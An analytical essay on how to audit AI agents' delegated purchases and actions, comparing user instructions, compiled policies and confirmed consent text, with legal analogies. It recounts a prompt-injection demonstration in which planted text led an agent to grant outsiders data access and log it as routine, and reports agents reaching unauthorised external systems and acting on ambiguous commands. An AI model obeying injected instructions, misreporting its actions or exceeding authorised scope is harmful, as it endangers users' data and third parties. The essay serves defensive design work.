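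Suppose a user asks an assistant for running shoes under $80, with no leather, and tells it to check with them first if the shop does not accept returns. The assistant tells a shopping agent to find "running shoes, under $80, no leather". The shopping agent picks a pair and tells a payment agent to pay the shop $75. The payment conforms to the last instruction in the chain. If the shoes turn out to be leather, an auditor can find the broken limit in the message to the shopping agent. If the shop refuses returns, the auditor can find the missing check only by reading the user's own request, because the assistant dropped that condition and nobody asked the user. Jiang and colleagues distinguish a constraint that an action violates from a check that is absent from the record, and they note that each needs different evidence.

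The proposed remedy has two parts. An agent that rewrites a task may narrow the permission it received but never widen it. A representation of the original limits, called a "constraint envelope", is passed along with the task, and the system that finally carries out the action must compare the action with those limits.

This supports keeping the original but does not make the user's words the test. Someone has to derive the envelope from those words, and Jiang and colleagues leave its format to other specifications. If the assistant omits the condition about returns from the envelope, every later comparison will succeed. The rule against widening similarly protects the first translation even if it was wrong. It also does not help a user whose permission has become too narrow, like the one whose purchase failed at 23:30. The draft analyzes threats but does not measure how much meaning a typical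 chain loses.

### Checking actions against a stated purpose

Some systems already check an agent's actions against what it is supposed to be doing as well as what its account allows. In *Permission isn't purpose*, Sinha and Zaharia describe how Omnigent, an open-source system from the data company Databricks, does this. Their demonstration uses an agent that checks data quality. It has tools for reading tables, posting to a dashboard, and giving other people access to a table. It needs the last tool for other jobs.

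A user asked the agent to check the customers table and post a summary. An attacker had left a fake system message about an audit in one of the table's fields, instructing the agent to give an outside address access to the data. In the first run, the agent obeyed and logged the grant as routine audit activity. Its account had the necessary permission, so a permissions check found nothing wrong. For the second run, Sinha and Zaharia attached a declared purpose to the session. Omnigent let the agent read the table, required a person to approve posting the summary to the dashboard, and blocked the access grant.

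The experiment is a single demonstration by the system's makers, but it clearly shows why permission is a poor measure of authority. An auditor who had only the first run's log would have seen a permitted action with a plausible explanation. With the user's request as well, the auditor would have seen immediately that nobody had asked for the action.

Omnigent, however, tests actions against a compiled policy rather than the request itself. A person describes the purpose in ordinary language, the agent drafts a policy from the description, and the person approves it. The policy in the demonstration gives a verdict for each tool. If a policy of this kind had no further conditions, an agent that read the payroll table when the user had named the customers table would pass. The agent cannot loosen the policy afterwards, because it has no tool for removing or editing policies and a new policy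 cannot override an existing denial. But how faithfully the policy reflects the person's description still depends on the agent's draft and the person's review.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, comes closer to using the words themselves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that it cannot sway the reviewer toward a generous reading. The reviewer treats the user's request as the limit of the agent's authority, so an action is not authorized merely because it relates to the user's goal. If a user says "clean up old branches", for example, the reviewer should block the agent from deleting branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their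 own machine.

Anthropic also tried a reviewer that saw the actions without the user's messages. It let through the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The reviewer therefore needed the messages to recognise authorised actions as well as to catch unauthorised ones.

Reading the user's words is still error-prone. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, mostly because the reviewer thought the user had consented to more than they had. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, objects that any such protection is non-deterministic, and he would rather confine an agent with fixed limits on file and network access. Anthropic has nevertheless made auto mode standard for many customers, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In a separate product, Databricks offers both exact rules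 and a model's judgement. It recommends rules for precise requirements and judgement for questions of intent that no exact rule captures.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also separates technical access from authority. It reports that Anthropic's models reached the real systems of three outside organisations during the company's own security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic still calls the access unauthorised, so it does not treat an open connection as permission.

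The report gives less support to the view that written instructions should be the only standard. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where the models could look, and the company thinks they were doing what the test asked, mostly because they wrongly believed the targets were simulated. But the organisations had never agreed to take part, and no wording in the prompt could have consented on their behalf, because a principal can authorise an agent to do only what the principal is entitled to do. Anthropic does think that clearly stating which systems were in and out of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

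### Vague words and second thoughts

Many people will distrust this position because users can change their story. Someone who asked an agent for cheap headphones and got a $48 pair might see the same pair elsewhere for $30 and insist that "cheap" had meant $20. If users could define their words afterward, they could challenge any purchase, and no provider could safely accept an instruction containing a word as vague as "cheap".

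Under Section 2.02, the test is what the agent could reasonably understand when it acted, so users do not have that power, and a meaning they kept private does not count. The buyer of the headphones would lose unless an earlier message had put the agent on notice of the lower figure. Users would also be bound by their own slips. Someone who says the 11th but means the 12th has authorised a purchase on the 11th, unless the agent had reason to suspect a mistake. The provider is protected when its software makes a reasonable choice that disappoints the user.

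Signing the user's sentence before the purchase, as the client does in Liu and Zhu's design, also helps because the parties then argue about what a fixed text means rather than what someone remembers saying. But the client is the provider's software. If a user says "fifteen dollars" and the client writes down "fifty", the client signs a supposed original that already contains a translation error. A provider could also keep one sentence and discard the conversation that explained it. Since the provider controls the recording, an auditor would have good reason to hold gaps in it against the provider.

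Vagueness in the user's words matters less than it first appears. An auditor can decide whether the policy was outside the range of reasonable readings without having to turn "cheap" into a number. For many divergences this is easy; for example, no reading of "Nov 11 night" includes the early morning of the 14th. Cases near the edge of the range are harder, and they depend on how consistently people or models read the same instruction.

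An agent that cannot tell what the user means can also ask. In an example from Anthropic, a user told an agent working on a shared computing cluster to "cancel my job". The agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. A reasonable person in the agent's position would have noticed the ambiguity and asked which job to cancel. If the user's words take priority, a provider cannot resolve such ambiguities in its own favour by writing a precise policy.

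The position is weakest when the user has said two different things. The user who asked for size 8 later signed a mandate for size 9, and a signature is also a manifestation of what the user wants. The provider could argue that the later statement replaced the earlier one, and that would be a good argument if the user had changed the size. But the provider's software introduced the 9, even though it had the user's message asking for an 8. A reasonable agent would have pointed out the difference before asking for a signature, and could not have taken the user's failure to notice it as a change of mind.

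## The case for the text the user confirmed

The provider's best answer to a complaint about the size 9 shoes is that the user approved them. If the confirmed text governs, that answer settles most disputes. Under that rule, an auditor compares the purchase with the description on the approval screen, because it is the last version of the task the user is known to have seen and accepted.

The confirmed text has an advantage over the user's own words when those words were vague. A user who asks for "something cheap", sees "Add items under $50 to cart" and presses "Allow" has accepted a specific limit. If the agent then spends $48, the user can't argue that "cheap" meant $20, and nobody has to decide how a reasonable agent would have understood the word. The confirmed text also has an advantage over the policy, which the user normally never sees. If the policy permits a price of exactly $50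 but the screen showed "under $50", the user can hold the provider to the displayed text.

The confirmed text is a poor guide to anything it leaves out. Suppose the user who wanted running shoes under $80, with no leather, approves a screen that mentions only the shoes and the price. An auditor who looked only at that screen would treat a leather pair as authorised. But the user never withdrew the condition about leather and could reasonably assume the agent remembered it. It makes more sense to let the confirmed text replace the user's original words only on points that both address.

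### What the authorization server signs

The draft on authorization evidence by Liu and colleagues describes how to preserve the confirmed text. The agent asks the authorization server for a token and includes a request for evidence. If the server requires the user's consent, it replies with the address of a consent page. The agent opens the page in the user's browser and checks back with the server at intervals. The page describes the operation, such as "Add items under $50 to cart on your behalf". When the user clicks "Allow", the server records the text, the type of action and the time on its own clock. It adds a unique identifier, signs the record and places it in the token that the agent collects.

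The server copies the identifier and the three recorded items into a new object, puts them into a standard form so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and signs the result. Anyone with the server's public key can later detect a change of even one character. A shop can also check that the approval came before the token. In the draft's sample, it came 105 seconds earlier. Liu and Zhu's November example would fail this check, because the approval came fifteen minutes after the token.

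The record preserves the text but not how it was displayed, so an auditor can't tell how large it was, what else was on the screen or whether the user had to scroll to see it. The recorded type of action can also be uninformative. Liu and colleagues define a confirmation as an explicit action by the user, yet their list of recommended values includes "implicit_consent". An auditor who finds that value would have to find out what, if anything, the user did.

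The evidence signature also doesn't cover the audit trail, which holds a label for the amount of interpretation and a reference to the agent's original proposal. Normally the signature on the whole token protects these fields. But some servers issue opaque tokens, which are strings that a shop sends to the server to get the details. In that case, as Liu and colleagues note, the evidence signature is the only one protecting the record. Someone with access to the server's files could change the label from "high" to "low" without invalidating the evidence signature.

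The evidence signature doesn't cover the policy either. In the draft's complete sample token, the confirmed text appears in one entry and the web address of a Rego policy in another. The token's signature shows that the server issued the two entries together, but not that the policy means the same thing as the text. The sample contains no hash of the policy, so the signature would not reveal a later change to the file at that address.

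The reference to the proposal is supposed to let an investigator compare what the agent first requested with what the server authorised. However, the reference is optional, and the draft defines no way to retrieve the proposal. The reference is an identifier for the server's internal use, so an auditor would have to ask the server's operator for the proposal, and the operator may not have kept it.

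Liu and colleagues warn that even a perfect signature proves only that the server recorded a confirmation, since a dishonest or compromised server could invent the whole record. In the abstract of their first version, they promised "cryptographic proof of user consent", but in the second they more cautiously changed "consent" to "confirmation". Elsewhere in the second version, they still claim that the signature proves the server "witnessed the user's consent", which is hard to reconcile with their warning.

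These are reasons to treat the record with care, but it is still useful. An honest server creates it before anyone knows there will be a dispute. The draft also recommends that shops log a summary of the displayed text with each operation. Unlike the log in the Rego draft, this log lets an auditor compare the purchase with what the user apparently approved.

### The label for interpretation

Liu and colleagues use "semantic expansion" to mean translating a user's intent into specific operations. They call the label's four values "semantic expansion" levels and illustrate each with a request.

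| Level | Meaning | Example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user gave exact parameters | The user specifies a transfer of $100 to account X |
| Low | The system applied minor defaults | For "add to cart", the system assumes a quantity of one and the saved shipping address |
| Medium | The system interpreted qualitative terms | For "buy cheap headphones", the system sets a limit of $50 and chooses a product category |
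| High | The system expanded a broad goal into a plan | For "plan my trip to Tokyo", the agent derives a flight search, a hotel booking and an itinerary |

An auditor could use the label to decide which delegations to review first. A provider with thousands of them might review those marked "high" before those marked "none", or check whether complaints are more common at some levels than at others. A wrong label, such as "none" for a request containing the word "cheap", would suggest that the system had failed to detect that it was interpreting the request. The label can also count against the provider, which can hardly argue later that a policy it marked "medium" only repeated what the user had said.

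But the label measures how much the system interpreted, not how well. A transfer marked "none" is still wrong if the system wrote account Y, and a minor default can have serious consequences if the saved shipping address is the user's old flat. A plan marked "high" may be exactly what the user wanted. In the November example, "medium" fairly describes how the system interpreted "cheap", but it doesn't reflect the error in the dates.

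The draft doesn't specify who chooses the level. If the agent does, the same model that misread a word may also rate how much it interpreted. Liu and colleagues claim that the evidence and audit trail together show "the reasoning process" behind the translation, but none of the fields they define holds any reasoning or the user's original words. The label is useful for selecting cases to investigate, but the investigation has to rely on other records.

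### Who writes the words on the screen

Liu and colleagues don't explain how the server composes the description on its consent page. AP2 is stricter about what displays the text to the user, though not about where the wording comes from. It bans only one of its five roles, the Trusted Surface, from using a language model. The ban fits the assumption in AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* that an attacker may control any model. A hijacked model in charge of the screen could show the user one purchase and obtain a signature for another.

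AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to establish trust in the screen. An outside company that issues the user's credential can vouch for the screen, or merchants can rely on the agent provider, which shows the screen in its own app and signs on the user's behalf. In the second case, the provider must keep the signing key out of the agent's reach. This protects the user from a hijacked agent but not from a dishonest provider, because the provider whose translation is in dispute also controls the evidence that the user approved it.

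The concern is older than AI agents. In 1998 the cryptographers Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS, for a requirement on digital signatures. Their company, Cryptomathic, explains in *What is WYSIWYS?* that it means being able to show that the text on the signer's screen was authentic and that the signer could sign only if nobody had tampered with the document.

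*What You See Is What You Sign* (Scheibelhofer, 2001) gives examples of ordinary documents that fail this test. A file can contain white text on a white background, or a small program that changes what is displayed over time, so a person may sign something they never saw. Scheibelhofer's solution is to separate the data from the instructions for displaying it. For example, a ministry could define the fields of a sales contract and sign a stylesheet that turns those fields into a readable page. Anyone could then write a contract, but not even its author could change how it looked to the signer.

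Standards for signing structured documents adopted a similar principle. W3C (2009), the organisation that develops web standards, calls it the "sign what you see" requirement. A message in the archives of OASIS, another standards body, reproduces the original guidance, which offers two methods. The signer can sign exactly what was on the screen, even as an image, although software will then have difficulty using it. Or the signer can sign the data together with the stylesheet that produced the display. In a discussion of the guidance, Reagle proposed that the signature should also cover any stylesheet stored elsewhere, because someone could change it later.

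Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues argue in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that the slogan is still too strong, because signers see only one possible representation of the bits they sign. They therefore propose a test that compares two displays of the same file. If `F_S` turns the file into what the signer sees, and `F_V` turns it into what a later verifier sees, the test requires `F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)`, where `≡` means that the two displays have the same meaning, even if they look different. This must hold at any time after the signing and on any computer.

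The older principle equates two things that come from the same file. In the OAuth sample, the user reads the confirmed text, while the shop's engine reads the policy, which is a separate file. The two could disagree even if each displayed correctly on every computer. To apply the principle to an agent, a designer would have to generate the user's text from the policy that the engine enforces.

For simple policies, a fixed rule can produce the text the user sees. AP2's amount constraint has a field for the maximum, so a program can read 20000 from it and display "Spend at most $200.00". If the agent changes the field, the sentence changes too. A correct rule can't contradict the policy, but a language model describing it could write "under $200", leave out the limit or give a different number. A correct rule that read the month from the token could not have produced the "Dec 11" slip in the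 November example.

Programmers can write incorrect rules. A rule that mistook cents for dollars would turn the $200 limit into $20,000, but it would make the same mistake for every user, so a tester could find it before release. Omissions are harder to find. If a rule displayed the November condition without the token's validity period, every line would be accurate, but the user would not see the gap that permitted the purchase on the 14th. The screen will also describe the wrong shoe if the program displays the title in AP2's mandate and the agent has attached "Red Style" to the blue shoe's identifier.

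Fixed rules also work only when the policy has a limited set of fields. A Rego policy is a small program, and no list of prepared sentences could describe every program an agent might write. Designers therefore have to restrict what a policy can contain if they want the screen to describe it faithfully, and they will probably need a person or a model to describe more flexible policies.

Even if deterministic code displays the confirmation screen, the screen can misstate what the user is signing if the model supplies the text. In a sample request in *Agent Authorization*, the agent sends the user's wallet two objects. One contains the text for the confirmation screen, including the merchant's name, the amount "USD 150.00" and a table listing one "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit". The other contains the mandates for signature, with the amount as 15000 cents. The two agree, but the agent assembled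 both, and the sample includes no step in which the wallet compares them. If the agent wrote 51000 in the mandate, deterministic code could display $150 and sign a mandate for $510.

AP2 does not permit this. The sample is only an illustration, and AP2 requires the Trusted Surface to show the user the content of the mandate. A wallet could meet that requirement by generating the screen from the mandate, or by refusing to sign when the two objects differ. But the checks that AP2 prescribes for disputes don't compare the mandate with the screen, so an investigator who followed them would not notice if a wallet had not met the requirement.

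This matters because the mandate outlasts the screen the user saw. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, describes signed mandates as a "durable record of consent". According to the documentation of UCP, a shopping protocol designed to work with AP2, companies are expected to retrieve and verify mandates even months later. If fixed rules generated the display, an auditor can reproduce what the user saw from the mandate and the right version of the rules. If a model wrote the description, the auditor needs a stored copy, since the model may word it differently the next time.

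How much the third position adds therefore depends on how the system produces the description. When fixed rules generate a complete and correct description, the confirmed text and the policy agree, so it makes no difference which governs. The choice matters when the two can conflict, as they can when a model writes the description separately.

Even a faithful screen depends on the device behind it. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, argue that signing on a general-purpose computer is in principle untrustworthy, because it is extremely hard to establish that nobody has tampered with the machine. Some of that doubt also applies to a Trusted Surface that runs on a phone or laptop, since both are general-purpose computers. Josang and Alfayyadh propose an alternative method, but it applies directly only to plain-text documents.

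### Approval without reading

This assumes that the user reads the screen. People often press "Allow" just to make a box go away, and someone who uses an agent to save time may be especially likely to do so. If the user didn't read the text, it seems inaccurate to call it the last version they accepted.

The records don't show whether the user read the text before confirming it. Liu and colleagues' server records when the user clicked but not when the page opened, so an auditor can't tell whether the user looked at it for a second or a minute. A fingerprint or PIN is better evidence of who approved the text, but not of whether they read it. Neither Liu and colleagues' draft nor AP2's specification reports a test of how often users notice a wrong size or date on such a screen. Without such a test, claims about how well approval catches translation errors are guesses.

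Scheibelhofer considered forcing signers to view every part of a document, so that they could not later claim to have missed something. He then suggested requiring only that they be able to read everything, because a manager who signs an assistant's paperwork every day will not want to read the same document each time. That standard is realistic, but it means that a signature proves only that the signer had the opportunity to read the document.

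In contract law, courts generally judge assent objectively, by what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood from someone's words and conduct. A tenant who signs a lease without reading it is normally bound by it, because the landlord can see only the signature. By the same reasoning, a user who clicks "Allow" beneath "Add items under $50 to cart" has agreed to that description, even if they weren't paying attention. Otherwise, anyone who regretted a purchase could get out of it by claiming not to have read the text.

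The test also binds the provider. If the provider's app displayed "under $50", a reasonable user would take that to be the limit, even if the underlying policy permitted exactly $50 or contained more exceptions. The provider can't rely on a meaning found only in the code. Courts also tend to interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it, which would usually help the user when a description such as "items under $50" could refer to each item or to the whole basket.

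The objective test has limits. A click counts as assent only to terms that the screen made reasonably noticeable, so a date hidden behind a link may not bind the user. A party that knows, or should know, that the other has made a mistake also generally can't take advantage of it. The shop that saw only the mandate for size 9 could therefore rely on the user's approval, but the provider could not, because it also had the message asking for size 8.

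## The case for using both records, with a rule for conflicts

Neither record alone settles the dispute over the size 9 shoes for both the shop and the provider. The remaining position is to keep both the policy and the user's words, ask a separate question about each, and decide in advance what happens when they conflict.

### Two questions about one action

The auditor first tests conformance by asking whether the policy permitted the action, then tests fidelity by asking whether the policy matched the user's words on the point in dispute. The fidelity test is limited to that point because a policy can get the price right and the dates wrong. A user who complains that $48 was too much shouldn't win because the token lasted too long.

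The answers combine in four ways, and each combination suggests a different fault.

| | Policy faithful on this point | Policy unfaithful on this point |
|---|---|---|
| Action conformed | No fault. Evidence: the policy, the purchase details and the user's words. | Translation error. Evidence: the same records, plus the conversation, the agent's proposal and the confirmed text. |
| Action did not conform | Agent misconduct, and an enforcement failure if the action went through. Evidence: the log, and a record of what the agent read and did beforehand. | An over-narrow policy if the engine blocked the action, or an enforcement failure if it went through. Evidence: the log, including denials, and the user's words. |

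The November token illustrates all four. A $20 purchase at 02:00 on 12 November conforms to the policy, and most people would still call that hour the night of the 11th, so nobody is at fault. The $50 purchase at 03:00 on 14 November also conforms, but only because the policy has the wrong dates. The policy excludes the $20 purchase at 23:30 on 11 November, although the user asked for it, so the policy is too narrow. If the agent tried to spend $90 at noon on the 13th, the attempt would fall outside both records, and the auditor would want to know why the agent made it. An attacker may have hidden instructions in a product page, for example.

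To test conformance, the auditor should run the policy again and compare the result with the log. The result can depend on the time zone, which Liu and Zhu did not specify. An engine set to Shanghai time would treat 03:00 UTC as 11:00 and deny the purchase of 14 November.

Each cell in the grid gives only the most likely fault. In the Databricks demonstration, the agent that gave an outsider access to a table had permission to do so. The grid would correctly classify this as a translation error, because the permissions were broader than the user's request, but the agent had also obeyed an attacker.

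The label "translation error" can also obscure who is responsible. In the November example, the wrong dates came from the authorization server, not the agent's proposal. An auditor who compared only the user's sentence with the final policy would blame the agent for a change the server made. The web addresses in the example suggest the shop runs this server, so the provider may have a good defense against a complaint about the dates.

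Some systems may not keep the evidence needed to answer the fidelity question. In version 02 of their draft, Liu and Zhu have the agent build its request "without including the user's original natural language input". If no other part of the system stores the instruction, an auditor can establish that a purchase conformed to the policy but has no instruction to compare the policy with.

Since software can test only conformance, a provider could reasonably limit the costlier fidelity checks to complaints and a random sample. The sample should include denials, because users are unlikely to complain about an over-narrow policy. For example, someone whose agent bought nothing may assume that the shop had nothing cheap enough.

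### Three ways to choose between the records

The audit identifies a fault but doesn't determine whether the purchase counts as authorised. For that, the parties need a conflict rule.

Under the strictest rule, an action is authorised only if both records permit it. In UTC, the November token permits purchases between midnight and 06:00 on five mornings, or 30 hours in all. If "Nov 11 night" means 18:00 to 06:00, the user asked for 12 hours. The two periods overlap only from midnight to 06:00 on 12 November. Both test purchases fall outside the overlap, so the one on the 14th was unauthorised and the engine was right to deny the one at 23:30, although the user wanted it.

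This rule protects the user's money well, but it never holds a provider responsible for a policy that is too narrow, even one that permits nothing. It is also hard to apply before a purchase, because the engine checks only the policy. A system would need a second check against the user's words, like the model that reviews Claude Code's riskier actions. Without one, the rule takes effect only after the sale, and a shop could lose a sale that had passed every check the shop could run.

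The shop does better under a rule that applies the policy between the user and outsiders, such as the shop and the bank, and the user's words between the user and the agent provider. The user can't cancel the purchase of 14 November but can complain to the provider that its agent bought something three days late. The shop was entitled to refuse at 23:30 on the 11th, and the provider is responsible for the policy that led to the refusal. The rule that lets a bank pay by account number protects outsiders in a similar way.

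It can be hard to tell who counts as an outsider. In Liu and Zhu's design, the shop's server receives the user's sentence along with the condition. Applied here, the wire-transfer rule would protect a shop whose staff never read the sentence, but protecting a shop whose own server had set the wrong dates would be much harder to justify. A company that ran both the assistant and the shop would have received the instruction directly and could not claim to be an outsider.

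Alternatively, a rule can use the policy to determine what the engine should block and the original instruction to determine who was at fault. Under this rule, the engine correctly allowed the purchase of 14 November and correctly denied the one at 23:30, but whoever got the policy wrong is at fault for both results. This suits engineers, because the engine doesn't have to interpret English. However, it doesn't determine whether the sale of the 14th stands, so the shop, which did nothing wrong, still doesn't know whether it can keep the $50.

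Dividing by party and dividing by function also give different results when enforcement fails. Suppose a faulty engine lets the $20 purchase through at 23:30. If the policy governs between user and shop, the user could refuse to pay for exactly what they asked for, because the policy excluded the sale. If the original instruction decides fault, nobody has wronged the user, although the engine still needs repair.

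### Two texts with equal authority

An auditor could also look for a meaning that both records share before choosing between them. Lawyers have long used this approach, because many treaties and statutes exist in two or more languages with equal standing.

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties authenticated in several languages. Each text is equally authoritative unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one of them prevails. The Law Council of Australia's *Navigating the complexities of language and cultural interpretation in international law* explains that interpreters presume the terms have the same meaning in each text and, if they turn out to differ, reconcile them in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. A translation that the parties did not authenticate has equal standing only if the treaty or the parties give it that status.

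Article 33 has proved difficult to apply. *Reconciling divergent meanings in the interpretation of multilingual treaties* describes a "vacuum of practical guidance" on reconciling the texts and proposes its own three-step method. Martino argues in *Determining Indeterminacy* that the article offers a "mere veneer of certainty". Condon writes in *Plurilingual Interpretation in WTO Panel and Appellate Body Reports* that World Trade Organization tribunals depart significantly from the article.

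Instead of applying the method, tribunals often prefer the clearer text or the one in the language they know better, according to a commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 37*, which gives six language versions equal authority. This should worry anyone who wants to apply the method to agents, because a technical auditor would feel the same temptation. The policy is nearly always clearer than the user's sentence, and an engineer may well find it easier to work with. Auditors could easily end up relying on the policy alone, even if both records have equal authority in theory.

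Canada has more detailed rules, because Parliament enacts every federal statute in English and French and both versions are authentic. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Daoust* (2004). The owner and the manager of a pawn shop bought goods from an undercover officer, believing they were stolen, and prosecutors charged them with laundering the proceeds of crime. Both versions of the offence listed particular acts, such as transferring possession of property, but the English version also covered anyone who "otherwise deals with" it.

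The Court set out a procedure for such differences. If one version is ambiguous and the other is clear, the shared meaning is the clear one. If neither is ambiguous, or both are, the shared meaning is normally the narrower one. A court then checks whether that meaning is consistent with what Parliament intended. In this case, the legislative history showed that Parliament had meant to cover all dealings, but the Court applied the narrower French version anyway and upheld the acquittals. It reasoned that if judges could correct a clearly drafted statute, "an accused could not know the limits of his or her liability".

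Sullivan (2010), in *Some Problems with the Shared Meaning Rule*, agrees with the outcome but thinks the procedure treats two different situations alike. Her first example is an old offence of possessing an "instrument for house-breaking". The English version could mean a tool designed for burglary or any tool capable of it, while the French clearly meant any tool capable of it. Choosing the shared meaning is sensible here because French readers get the rule they read, and English readers could see that their version was unclear.

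Her other example is a tariff on "lobster" in English and "homard" in French. She assumes that both words are clear, and that "lobster" covers animals with or without claws while "homard" covers only those with claws. The narrower meaning fits inside the broader one, but choosing it would still surprise an English-speaking fisher who had relied on protection for clawless lobsters. One of the texts must contain a mistake, and the overlap doesn't show which one. Sullivan notes that Pierre-André Côté, whose account of the rule the Court had adopted, later rejected its preference for the narrower of two clear texts because he saw no rational basis for it.

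Both situations occur in the November example. "Cheap" is unclear and the policy's limit of 50 is clear, so an auditor can adopt $50 as the shared meaning if it is a reasonable price for the item. "Night" is more like "lobster", because it clearly covers both 23:30 and 03:00, while the policy clearly covers only the hours before six. Under the Court's approach, the shared meaning is the overlap, and both test purchases fall outside it. Under Sullivan's approach, the overlap has no special weight, and the auditor has to work out which record is mistaken. The user wanted a purchase on the night of the 11th, so the one on the 14th was unauthorised and the denial at 23:30 was wrong.

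The Court's presumption can be rebutted in principle, but Sullivan points out that it still changes the question judges ask. They ask whether there is enough evidence to displace the shared meaning, rather than which meaning is most plausible. If the other evidence is weak, the presumption decides the case. A similar presumption would decide many disputes about agents, because an agent's user may have left only one short sentence as evidence.

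She suggests that when the state has enacted two clear but conflicting rules, it should generally bear the burden of its mistake. Courts would then read criminal laws narrowly and laws that confer benefits broadly. An instruction to an agent resembles both kinds of law, since it limits what the agent may spend and requests a service. If the translator bears the burden of a bad translation, an auditor would read the permission to spend narrowly and the request for service broadly. The purchase of the 14th would again be unauthorised, and the 23:30 denial would again be a failure.

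Canadian courts still apply both approaches. In *Piekut v Canada (National Revenue)* (2025), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide when a bankrupt former student had ceased to be a student, which affects whether bankruptcy cancels the student's loans. Mondaq's *If I Could Turn Back Time* explains that a qualifying phrase applied to more of the section in French than in English, and that the Court used the narrower French text to limit the English.

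In February 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada took the opposite course for constitutional rights in *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador*. The province had at first refused a woman entry for her mother's funeral during the pandemic. The English text of the right at issue could have covered only people moving to a province to live there, while the French suggested a right to travel for any purpose. As Torys' *Supreme Court gives guidance on mobility rights and bilingual Charter interpretation* (2026) explains, the majority held that when the texts of a constitutional right diverge, courts should choose the reading that better protects the right, usually the broader one. The majority recognised a right to travel for any purpose, but the Court found the restrictions justified in the emergency.

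These cases apply to agents only in part. Parliament enacts both versions of a statute, so each is direct evidence of what it intended, but a user writes only the instruction. Unless the user has also adopted the policy, it resembles a treaty translation that the parties never authenticated, and there is little reason to give it equal weight as evidence of what the user meant.

A legislature also can't have one law for English speakers and another for French speakers, so if the two versions conflict, someone who relied on one of them will lose. In a private dispute, however, a different record can govern for each party. The shop can keep its sale under the policy while the provider compensates the user under the instruction, so both the shop and the user can rely on the text they had.

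| Conflict rule | $50 at 03:00 on 14 November | $20 at 23:30 on 11 November |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower record wins | Unauthorised | Rightly denied |
| Policy for outsiders, words for the provider | Sale stands if the shop is a true outsider; provider answers to the user | Shop may refuse; provider answers to the user |
| Policy for blocking, words for fault | Rightly allowed; translator at fault; status of the sale undecided | Rightly denied; translator at fault |
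| Shared meaning first, as in *Daoust* | Unauthorised | Rightly denied |
| Shared meaning first, as Sullivan proposes | Unauthorised | Wrongly denied |

The purchase of 14 November was wrong in some way under every rule, so the choice of rule mainly affects the shop. The results differ more sharply for the denial at 23:30. Under two of the rules, the denial was correct and the user has no grounds for complaint, even though the user asked for the purchase and never got it.

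### One document for people and programs

A designer can also prevent some conflicts by putting the human-readable and machine-readable terms in the same document. Ian Grigg developed this idea, the Ricardian contract, with Gary Howland for a payment system called Ricardo. Financial Cryptography's *Where is the Contract?* (2016) traces it to a start-up that wanted to trade bonds over the internet in 1996. A bond can have dozens of conditions, such as what happens after a hostile takeover, and many need paragraphs of legal prose that do not fit into database fields.

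Grigg's *The Ricardian Contract* defines a Ricardian contract as a single document in which an issuer offers a valuable right to holders. People can read it like a paper contract, and programs can read it like a database. The drafter writes an ordinary contract and marks values such as the parties, amounts and dates so that software can find them. The issuer signs the document and includes the keys needed to check the signature. Software then computes a hash of the signed text and puts that hash into every transaction record.

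The hash prevents what Grigg calls "frog-boiling", in which the stronger party gradually changes the terms. Any change to the contract produces a hash that doesn't match the one in the holders' records. This doesn't let weaker parties negotiate the terms, but it stops the stronger party from later claiming that different terms applied.

A shopping app could use the same technique for the confirmed text. The screen might show "Spend at most $50 on 11 November, between 18:00 and midnight", and the engine would read the amount, date and hours from that sentence. The "Dec 11" slip would then have changed both the rule and the description, so they would at least have agreed.

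However, software extracts only what someone has marked. In *Why the Ricardian Contract Came About*, Grigg describes the marked terms as a "handful of important values", and the rest is prose for people. If the sentence about leather isn't marked, the engine will ignore it. The software also has to interpret the words around a value correctly, or it may find the 50 in "under $50" and allow a purchase at exactly that price.

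A Ricardian contract also begins with a carefully drafted document, whereas an agent begins with a casual remark that someone has to translate into a contract. If a user asks for size 8 and the agent writes size 9, the document will be internally consistent but wrong. Grigg's "rule of one contract" makes the contract "the beginning and the end of the discussion", which would exclude the user's message, the record that reveals the mistake. The technique can combine the policy and the confirmed text into one record, but the auditor still has to compare that record with the original instruction.

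Parties that keep separate records can rank them with an order-of-precedence clause. Article 33 allows countries to do this in a treaty, and The DAO's terms did it by placing the code above the English explanation. A ranking makes disputes more predictable because the parties know in advance which text governs. Salembier, in *Rethinking the Interpretation of Bilingual Legislation*, criticises the shared-meaning rule because it "lacks predictive value".

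But ranking the records without any further rule can discard a restriction that appears in only one of them. Building contracts often rank written specifications above drawings, and many add that a detail found in only one counts as if it were in both. That clause distinguishes omissions from conflicts. If the user said "no leather" and the policy doesn't mention materials, the records don't conflict, and the restriction should apply even if the policy ranks first. Similarly, if the user said "cheap" and the policy sets a limit of 50, the limit fills in a detail the user left out and should apply even if the user's words rank first.

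A clause for agents would therefore need to define a conflict as well as rank the records. In disputes between the user and the provider, it might rank the user's words first, but only where no reasonable reading of them fits the policy. The provider will probably write the clause, though, and may prefer to rank its own policy first. The shop won't necessarily have agreed to the clause, so a rule that covers shops and banks would have to come from a payment network's terms or from legislation.

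### Choosing the convenient record

Keeping two records lets people wait to see which one suits them. Suppose the user learns of the $50 purchase of 14 November. If the price then rises to $80, the user can keep the goods and say nothing, but if it falls to $30, the user can cite the sentence about 11 November and demand a refund. The provider can likewise cite the policy to defend the purchase of the 14th, and the word "cheap" to defend a $60 purchase that broke the policy's limit.

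This objection defeats any system that treats both records as authoritative but has no rule for conflicts. It is weaker against a rule that sets what each record is used for before anyone knows how the purchase turned out.

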